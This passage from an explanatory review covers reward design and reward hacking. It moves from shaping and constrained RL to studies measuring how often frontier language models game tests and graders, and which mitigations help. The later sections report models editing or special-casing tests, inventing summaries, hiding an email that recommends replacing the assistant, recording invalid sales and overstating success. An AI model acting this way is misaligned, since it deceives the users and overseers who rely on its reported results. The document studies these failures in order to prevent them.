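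The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting both 10% too low limited the final score, and setting them 10% too high let the model optimize the rewards past the point where they were useful. Finding good thresholds requires some access to the true reward, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. They made the thresholds easier to find with a search that adjusts them during a single run, but the search still needs the evaluation score. The experiment covers one task with two rewards and no human ratings, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it scales.

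*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward and found that the function that bounded the multipliers made them respond too slowly. They stayed high long after the model had met its target, so the paper replaced the function with clipping.

### Engineering advice for AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its score under a formula that developers write. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guidance page for users, warns that if the score is a weighted sum of sub-scores, the system may raise one and ignore the others. It recommends lowering the weight of the sub-score that is rising and says this should take two or three trial runs. Lowering that weight may make another sub-score the easiest to raise, so it is worth testing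 again after each change.

The page also warns that AlphaEvolve may break a rule despite the penalty if doing so gives a higher total score. It suggests first increasing the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are "invalid regardless of score". This moves from a soft penalty towards a hard constraint, but the instruction is not enforced unless the scoring program also rejects such solutions. For certain forbidden functions, the page does recommend checking the code and returning no score if they appear.

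This is practical advice, and Google Cloud reports no controlled test of it. It is evidence of which problems the company's engineers consider worth warning about, but not of how often those problems occur or how well the remedies work.

### Whether constraints only move the problem

A constraint arguably just moves the difficulty of specifying a goal to another place, because the designer still has to know that plants matter, count the broken ones and choose a limit. It doesn't protect anything the designer leaves out of both the reward and the limits. The method in *IR³* also depends on what people already know. It limits how much suspicious features can contribute to a reward, but it identifies them from examples of gaming that somebody has already found.

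The objection is right about measurement. If the robot's limit applies only to broken plants that the camera sees, the robot can meet the limit by pushing the pieces behind a cupboard. A cost measure that training has to satisfy is a target, just like a reward, and needs the same checks.

But a limit can be easier to specify than a weight. In the plant example, the right penalty for a broken plant was 6 points because hurrying earned 3 points and broke a plant half the time. If the robot became steadier and broke a plant in only one hurried room in ten, the penalty would have to rise to 30, while the designer's limit of one plant per shift could stay the same. A designer who knows what damage is acceptable can state it directly, without working out how much cleaning a plant is worth each time the robot changes.

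## How designers write and check reward functions

A reward has to be correct, but the agent also has to be able to learn from it, and these two aims often conflict. Designers call a reward sparse if the agent rarely earns it, such as a single point for a spotless office. They usually make such a reward easier to learn from by adding points for signs of progress, such as approaching a mess. This is the most common kind of reward shaping. They then tend to adjust the points by hand until the agent does roughly what they wanted.

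### Points for progress

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

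*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a numerical example of a bonus that rewards the wrong behavior. A rider on a line of positions loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. The rider now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so moving back and forth earns 1 point every two steps. Without discounting, a rider who keeps doing this eventually earns more than any fixed reward for reaching the goal.

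The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had a similar incentive. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

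Randløv and Alstrøm had added the misleading points themselves, whereas the misleading points in the boat game were already part of it. In both cases, the agent could keep earning points for progress indefinitely without making any progress.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add such points safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

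F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential and has to pay when it goes back. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with the added rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa.

Suppose the office robot can travel in a loop from the lobby to the corridor, then to the kitchen door and back to the lobby. The kitchen is dirty, so the designer sets the potential to 0 at the lobby, 3 in the corridor and 6 at the kitchen door. The table compares the rewards from these potentials with a plain bonus of 3 for each move closer to the kitchen. It uses γ = 0.9 and discounts every amount to the start of the lap.

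| Move | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby to corridor | 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 |
| Corridor to kitchen door | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 6 − 3) = 2.16 |
| Kitchen door to lobby | 0 | 0.81 × (0.9 × 0 − 6) = −4.86 |
| Whole lap | 5.7 | 0 |

The robot profits from every lap under the plain bonus and gets nothing from any number of laps under the potential-based one.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over a long run the added rewards sum to

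[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, except the first, which is only subtracted, so the total is −Φ(s₀). The returns of all policies that start from the same state therefore change by the same amount, which preserves both their order and the gaps between them. As Klassen notes, this means a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

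Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal. The only exception is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use a plain bonus safely, but has to argue that it is safe instead of relying on the theorem.

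The ideal potential for each state is the best return the agent could achieve from it. A designer who knew these returns would have little need to train the agent, but an estimate is enough. In one gridworld that Klassen presents, each step costs a point and a move succeeds 80% of the time, so a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

If an episode stops after T steps, a term γᵀΦ(s_T) is left over, and the robot can keep part of the 6 points by waiting at the kitchen door until time runs out. Setting the final state's potential to zero removes this incentive.

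Even a correct potential does not fix a flawed base reward. If Clark and Amodei had added a potential for progress round the course to the game's own score, circling in the lagoon would still have earned more reward than finishing. The bonus in Osei's gridworld also left the best policy unchanged, and the agent trained on the cheap sensor still covered the dirt.

The theorem also does not determine which policy an agent will find in a given amount of training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that estimate the future reward of each action, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting those estimates from the potential. The potential therefore works like an initial guess. A good guess reduces the exploration needed, but a potential that rises towards a locked door sends the robot there first.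 If training ends before the robot has unlearned this, its policy may be worse than one trained without shaping.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

The theorem dates from 1999, but a review of reward functions for autonomous driving found little evidence that designers used it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and devised eight checks for reward functions.

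| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trajectories the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
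| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that the reward encourages | No blatant case; one car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people care about | – |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | – |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | All 8 teams that described their process |
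| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, say, or when an episode ends | 9 of 10 papers |

A trajectory is the full record of one episode. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

The shaping terms rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight. Each is usually good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues had studied eight of the 13 papers with shaping in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed a guarantee. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement because nobody had written down the true reward.

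The preference check compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through its journey. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the car that stayed parked.

The risk check goes further by asking how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the car succeeds with probability p, driving and parking are equally good when

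10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. With 10-kilometre trips and crashes halfway, this reward is content with a car that crashes every 55 kilometres. The strictest of the nine published rewards would have approved of a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American of 16 or 17, on a rough estimate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

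A large crash penalty can keep a car from learning to drive. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes in this example, the designer would have to subtract about 100,000 points for each crash. An untrained car crashes constantly, so it would soon learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but propose addressing it during training. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the car is ultimately trained on the right reward.

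These were research projects, mostly in simulation, and the review doesn't cover the systems in cars on the road. Its calculations also ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few minutes, and designers who had done so would probably have changed seven of these rewards.

### Design by trial and error

Knox and colleagues suggest that the review found few spectacular loopholes because the designers had watched their agents, caught the worst behaviour and changed the reward until that behaviour stopped. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same habit in a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, where 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

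To see how this affects rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty. The participants had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth, and most were doctoral students. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

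Participants could have used the score itself as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% added shaping. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards led to the right optimal policy. When the food and water were as far apart as possible, only 47% did, so 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

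One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1), being both was worst (−1), and being only hungry (0.3) was better than being only thirsty (−0.35). This ranking of individual states is defensible, but the optimal policy under it is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food risks a spell at −1. Most participants (83%) judged states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards.

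Their other concern was overfitting, where a reward suits one learning algorithm or its settings and works badly with others. They retested every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with DDQN, a method that estimates the value of each action, and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

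That criterion is broad, because it would count a final reward as overfitted if it was better with two algorithms and much worse with the third. A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. They then changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each experience alters the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, but this is weaker evidence of overfitting, since a different discount factor can change which policy is best.

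Designers might have done better with more than an hour, but most real tasks are far more complex than a gridworld with four adjustable numbers and give designers more ways to go wrong. At the least, the results are a reason to test a hand-tuned reward with a second algorithm before relying on it. Knox and colleagues would still allow tuning when the designer is adjusting a separate shaping term, or when an agent's behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what the task is.

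### Comparing rankings before training

Training an agent to find out whether a reward is any good is slow, and the verdict depends on the algorithm. A designer can instead collect some trajectories, rank them by preference, and check whether the reward puts them in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient:

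σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Without ties, it is the share of pairs ranked the same way minus the share ranked in opposite ways.

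Their example uses the driving values given earlier (10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash) and adds a gamble with a 90% chance of a successful trip and a 10% chance of a crash. The gamble is worth 4 points on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would rather stay parked. The reward function's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Including gambles lets the designer test how the reward function handles risk as well as how it ranks definite outcomes.

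Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions, because the added rewards then change both returns by the same amount. A designer can therefore check a shaped reward directly. The proof covers tasks that never end.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. All could see 12 trajectories ranked by a supposed expert.

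| Information given with the two rewards | Better reward chosen | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants also decided faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the timings exclude ranking the trajectories. The expert's ranking came from the game's true score, so the experiment shows how useful the coefficient is when the preferences behind it are perfect.

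*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test. Another 11 practitioners had to set all eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft should land on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips. Every participant could see how the current weights scored each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

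The difference passed a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but very few people took part. The average of 20% has a standard error of 20 points, as it would if one of five participants had produced a near-perfect reward and the other four useless ones. Participants with the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient directly. In three standard simulations, these models did as well as or better than models trained in the usual way on the same kind of preferences.

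How much a high coefficient should reassure a designer depends on the trajectories used to compute it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, generated by partly training agents on several different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, evaluating rewards with 12 trajectories gave nearly the same results as using 1,200. But in a larger world, a sample might omit the one exploit that matters, such as pouring the bleach down the drain.

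### Rewards written by language models

A designer who finds weights hard to choose might prefer to describe the goal in words. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, as the reward function. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective, a summary of the episode and a question asking whether the episode met the objective. A "yes" gave a reward of 1 and a "no" gave a reward of 0.

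One task was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other may refuse, leaving both with nothing. The agent had to learn which offers a particular user would refuse, for example any below 30%. With ten examples, GPT-3 labelled offers about as well as a small classifier trained on them. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate, while the classifier, which could not use the explanation, got worse. Across three kinds of game, agents trained with GPT-3's rewards matched the objective 35% more accurately on average than those trained with the comparison methods.

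Most of these games last a single step, and the experiments mostly used objectives simple enough to write as a formula. Ten people also tried the method and rated their agent much closer to their wishes than an agent trained for a different objective. That is an easy comparison to win, and it doesn't show how close their agent came to what they wanted.

Other researchers had the language model write the reward as program code, which takes much less computation than consulting the model about every episode. Eureka (Ma and others, 2023) is a well-known example. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model proposes a reward, the system tries it out, and the model revises it based on the resulting behaviour. This automates trial and error, and the result depends on how the system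 judges the behaviour. If it used the score in CoastRunners, the system would count a reward that led the boat to the lagoon as an improvement.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested what language models can do without that feedback. They used the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues, with two true rewards for each, and asked Gemini 3 to write a reward. In some runs, Gemini received only the task and a list of what the agent could observe. In others, it also received a description of the objective, either one that a careful person might write or a more detailed one that another model wrote after reading the true reward's code. They computed each reward's trajectory alignment coefficient over 500 real trajectories. Even with the most detailed description, Gemini often wrote a reward no better aligned than one written with no description.

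The method they propose, called EARS, asks the language model for the ingredients of the reward and gets the weights from preferences:

1. One model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about and write a few measurable features as code, such as the share of the population in critical condition, with a plausible range for each.
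2. The system draws imaginary outcomes at random from those ranges. It picks a pair whose ranking is still uncertain and whose outcomes differ in at most two features, for example few critical cases under a long strict lockdown against more cases under looser rules.
3. Someone, or another language model, says which outcome is better. The system adds the answer to its data and repeats the second step.
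4. It finds weights for the features that fit all the answers.

No agent has to act in the environment at any stage. The table shows the coefficients for two of the six true rewards. For these results, a language model gave the preferences based on the same description that the reward-writing model received.

| True reward | Description | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, health first | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
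| Glucose, health first | Detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, average speed only | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, average speed only | Detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS also did better in most of the other comparisons, though not for a traffic reward that balanced speed against safe distances, where it did worse with the realistic description. The table suggests that the model can turn a single quantity into code but has trouble weighting several quantities properly. That would explain why preferences between concrete outcomes help, since each answer is about a trade-off. But each figure is an average of only three runs.

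When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated exact preferences instead, EARS also did about as well as methods that learn from real trajectories. That comparison probably makes EARS look better than it is. To get preferences between imaginary outcomes, they first expressed the true reward in terms of the new features, and they fitted that expression to the same 500 trajectories on which they later tested the result.

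It is still uncertain whether such rewards track intent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no agents on the new rewards, because training in these simulations took too much computation, so nobody knows what an agent would do to maximize them. The study also had no human participants, and some of the imaginary outcomes are physically impossible, which might confuse a human judge. The "true" rewards are themselves only formulas. The language model best reproduced the one for average speed, but rewarding average speed led a car to stop on the slip road in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment. A model that matches a formula perfectly also reproduces its flaws, which is a reason to apply inverse reward design to rewards written by models too.

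### Checking a cleaning reward

Suppose a designer drafts this reward for the office robot: 5 points for each mess it puts in the bin, −10 for each plant it breaks, −0.1 for each step it spends working, and 0.5 for each step that brings it closer to a mess. An episode lasts 100 steps, the office has four messes, and future rewards are not discounted. Before training, the designer writes down four trajectories and ranks them.

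| Trajectory, from best to worst | Draft reward | Potential-based bonus | The same, with −30 per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean everything carefully in 40 steps | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Stay on the charging dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pace to and fro beside a mess for 100 steps | 15 | −10 | −10 |
| Clean everything in 30 steps and break a plant | 13 | 7 | −13 |
| **Alignment coefficient** | **0.33** | **0.33** | **1** |

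Both cleaning trajectories include 12 steps towards a mess, and pacing includes 50. The draft reward therefore ranks pacing above staying on the dock, the same mistake as in the bicycle example. A potential-based bonus instead adds the same constant to all four returns (left out of the table), so pacing falls to last place. The coefficient stays the same because the trajectory that breaks a plant, which had ranked below pacing, now ranks above it. Subtracting 30 points for breaking a plant puts all four trajectories in the designer's order.

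The risk check shows how much risk of breaking a plant the robot would accept, which the ranking did not. Hurrying earns 17 points if no plant breaks, so the robot would hurry rather than stay on the dock if hurrying breaks a plant on fewer than 57% of shifts. It would hurry rather than clean carefully if hurrying breaks a plant on fewer than one shift in 30. The designer may be happy with the one-in-30 threshold but appalled by the 57% threshold.

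A fifth trajectory reveals a worse fault. After cleaning the four messes, the robot spends the remaining 60 steps spilling and cleaning up ten new ones, and earns 60 points. The designer would rank this trajectory second, since the office ends up clean, but the reward ranks it first. The two rankings still agree on nine of the ten pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.8. The coefficient can be high despite this fault because it gives every pair the same weight, while training pushes the robot toward the top-ranked trajectory.

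## Tests and graders as rewards for language models

Developers now often train language models on mathematics and programming using automatic checks instead of a reward model learned from people's preferences. The model is rewarded if its code produces the expected results on chosen inputs, or if its final answer matches a stored one. Developers can have another language model grade work that has no single correct answer, either as a whole or against a rubric (a list of criteria), but these grades, like the automatic checks, measure only part of the goal.

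| Check | What it observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program's output for chosen inputs | Mistakes on every other input |
| Answer checker | The final answer | Wrong reasoning and lucky guesses |
| Rubric | The listed criteria | Any quality missing from the list |
| Model grader | Whatever the grader notices | Errors beyond its skill, and claims it has no way to check |

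A check can observe a very small part of what a model does. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the training tasks are hard programming contest problems, each with at most ten test assertions. The reward combines the test result with a score for the format of the model's reasoning, so it doesn't depend on how the program handles untested inputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, points out that test-based rewards for repairs to existing software usually depend only on the final state of the files. Such a reward is the same whether the model tracks down the fault or copies the fix from the project's history.

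### A lookup table that passes every visible test

Suppose a model must write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The five visible tests use the years 1996, 2001, 2004, 2019 and 2024, and a program that passes all five earns the full reward. Ten held-out tests, which the model never sees, use 1900, 2000, 2008, 2010, 2015, 2016, 2023, 2028, 2032 and 2100.

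| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table: "yes" for 1996, 2004 and 2024, otherwise "no" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| "Yes" if the year divides by 4 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| The full rule | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

All three programs earn the full reward, so the reward does not train the model to write the correct one over the others. Capping the reward would not help, because all three would still earn the same amount.

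The held-out tests expose the lookup table, but they also fail the program that divides by 4, which is an honest but incomplete attempt, so failing them does not prove gaming. The choice of held-out tests also matters. Only 97 of every 400 years are leap years, so a program that always answers "no" passes five tests on random years about a quarter of the time. With twenty tests, it passes 0.4% of the time.

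### How often finished models game their checks

A finished model earns no reward for its score in an evaluation. If it games the evaluation anyway, it probably learned to do so in training, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies that it occurred in at least 30% of runs. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, and METR suspects that this made the function easier to game and made the model more likely to think of gaming it. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and ran in different software, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

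A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of gaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It did not report the rate, but it showed how much the gaming affected its main measurement, the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
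|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings for the broadest study, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, which also covers work outside programming. They class the first three settings below as coding tasks.

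| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Easy programming problems | Passing a test whose expected output is wrong |
| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty |
| Customer service | Withholding the link for ratings from rude customers |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
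| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer because the grader will reward it |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

The models included Grok 4, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Every frontier model gamed some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the two Claude models the lowest. These models are now at least a generation old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

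Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied what drives gaming by comparing four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to game it. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

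*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how often 13 models gamed long tasks with tools, such as processing data or searching through logs. The rate of gamed attempts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models gamed more on harder versions of the tasks, which took more work to complete honestly but offered the same shortcuts. On these, the two Claude models reached 1.8% and 1.2%. The paper's smallest figures need some caution because it reports a rate of 0.3% for one model on one family of tasks, but the stated sample has fewer than a hundred scored attempts per family, so a single gamed attempt would exceed 1%.

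In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming directly by giving models programming tasks that they could not pass honestly. They altered the tests in two public benchmarks to contradict the written specification, either by changing one expected output or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop if a test was wrong. A program that follows the specification fails these tests, so the share of tasks that a model passes is its gaming rate. On repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On self-contained contest problems with one changed output, it passed only 2.9%. Some passes may be honest misreadings, because in a large project an existing test can be good evidence of what the project's maintainers want.

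*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects figures for newer models from METR and from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. These figures are in the last two rows of the table.

| Model | Tasks | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | METR's HCAST | 0.7% of runs |
| 13 models | *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, standard versions | 0% to 13.9% |
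| GPT-5 | *ImpossibleBench*, repairs with one wrong expected output | 76% of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of MirrorCode | Attempted in about 80% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful runs retrieved a known solution |

These rates measure different things. The Cursor figure is a share of successes, as judged by another model, while the MirrorCode figure includes attempts that failed. Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but its successor tried to game most of its runs on MirrorCode. The difference in tasks probably explains more of that contrast than the change of version, though nobody has run both models on both sets of tasks. Rogero also cites an analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, that flagged nearly 2% of real programming sessions as severe cases of overstating success or evading review. Of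 these figures, that one is the closest to a rate for ordinary use.

### Hidden and read-only tests

The controlled evidence for most design rules comes from models that had already been trained. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on the software repairs. When the models could not see the tests, gaming fell almost to zero, but performance on the original, solvable tasks also fell. When the models could read the tests but not change them, performance recovered, and gaming fell most for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited the tests. Other models could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected result.

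The near-zero rate of gaming with hidden tests follows partly from the experiment's design, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong expected output it has never seen. The rate is therefore better evidence that hiding tests makes gaming fail than that models stop trying. Making gaming fail may be enough for a designer who only wants the score to be right.

Hiding tests from a model can lower its performance because programmers also use tests to learn what the software has to do. A designer can limit this loss by showing the model some tests and keeping others for scoring. Google Cloud similarly advises AlphaEvolve users to keep the scoring code in a file the model cannot see and to check the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment.

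### Clearer instructions

The wording of a prompt can greatly reduce how often a model games its tests, but the effect varies by task. On contest problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. On the software repairs, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

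The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No program could do both, so a model that gamed the tests was still obeying half of its instructions. That conflict explains only part of the effect, because both GPT-5 and o3 still gamed the tests more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked only for a program that followed the specification.

METR had less success with instructions. On one research task, it ran o3 20 times with each of five prompts.

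| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support medical research | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, so the table gives no good evidence that any of the additions worked. Not knowing what the user wanted does not explain the failure. After o3 gamed a different task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

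Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues instead named the exact exploit to avoid in each setting. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Gaming nearly vanished in the sales setting but fell only slightly in the programming settings. The researchers expect weaker effects in real use, because designers probably would not know every exploit and so could not write such specific instructions.

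### Permission to report an impossible task

A model may game a check because it has no honest way to finish the task. Zhong and colleagues told models that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a phrase that ended the run and called for a human. On repair tasks with contradictory tests, this option lowered GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with slightly worse results on solvable tasks. It reduced gaming much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

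The eight-setting study found a similar pattern. Giving models a permitted way out of the task sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, while the other models gamed at the same rate or slightly more. In data entry, where the model could skip the empty file, the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The effect was weaker in the programming settings.

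Neither study trained models with this option, and the reward for a report would be hard to set. If a report earns nothing and gaming earns a point, training still favours gaming. If every report earns 0.3 points, a model does better by giving up on any task it would solve less than 30% of the time. A designer could avoid this by mixing in tasks known to be impossible and rewarding only correct reports, but would then need to know which of the other tasks are sound.

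### Removing faulty tasks

*ImpossibleBench* also shows what a faulty test can provoke, which is a reason to remove such tests before training. A faulty task does particular damage in GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. In its usual form, each answer's influence on the model is

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where the mean and standard deviation cover the answers in the group. Suppose the model writes eight programs for a task with one wrong test. Seven are correct and earn 0, while one games the wrong test and earns 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the gamed answer gets a push of +2.6 and each correct answer gets −0.4. On a sound task where all eight programs are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A small share of faulty tasks can therefore have a large share of the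 influence, especially once the model has mastered the sound ones.

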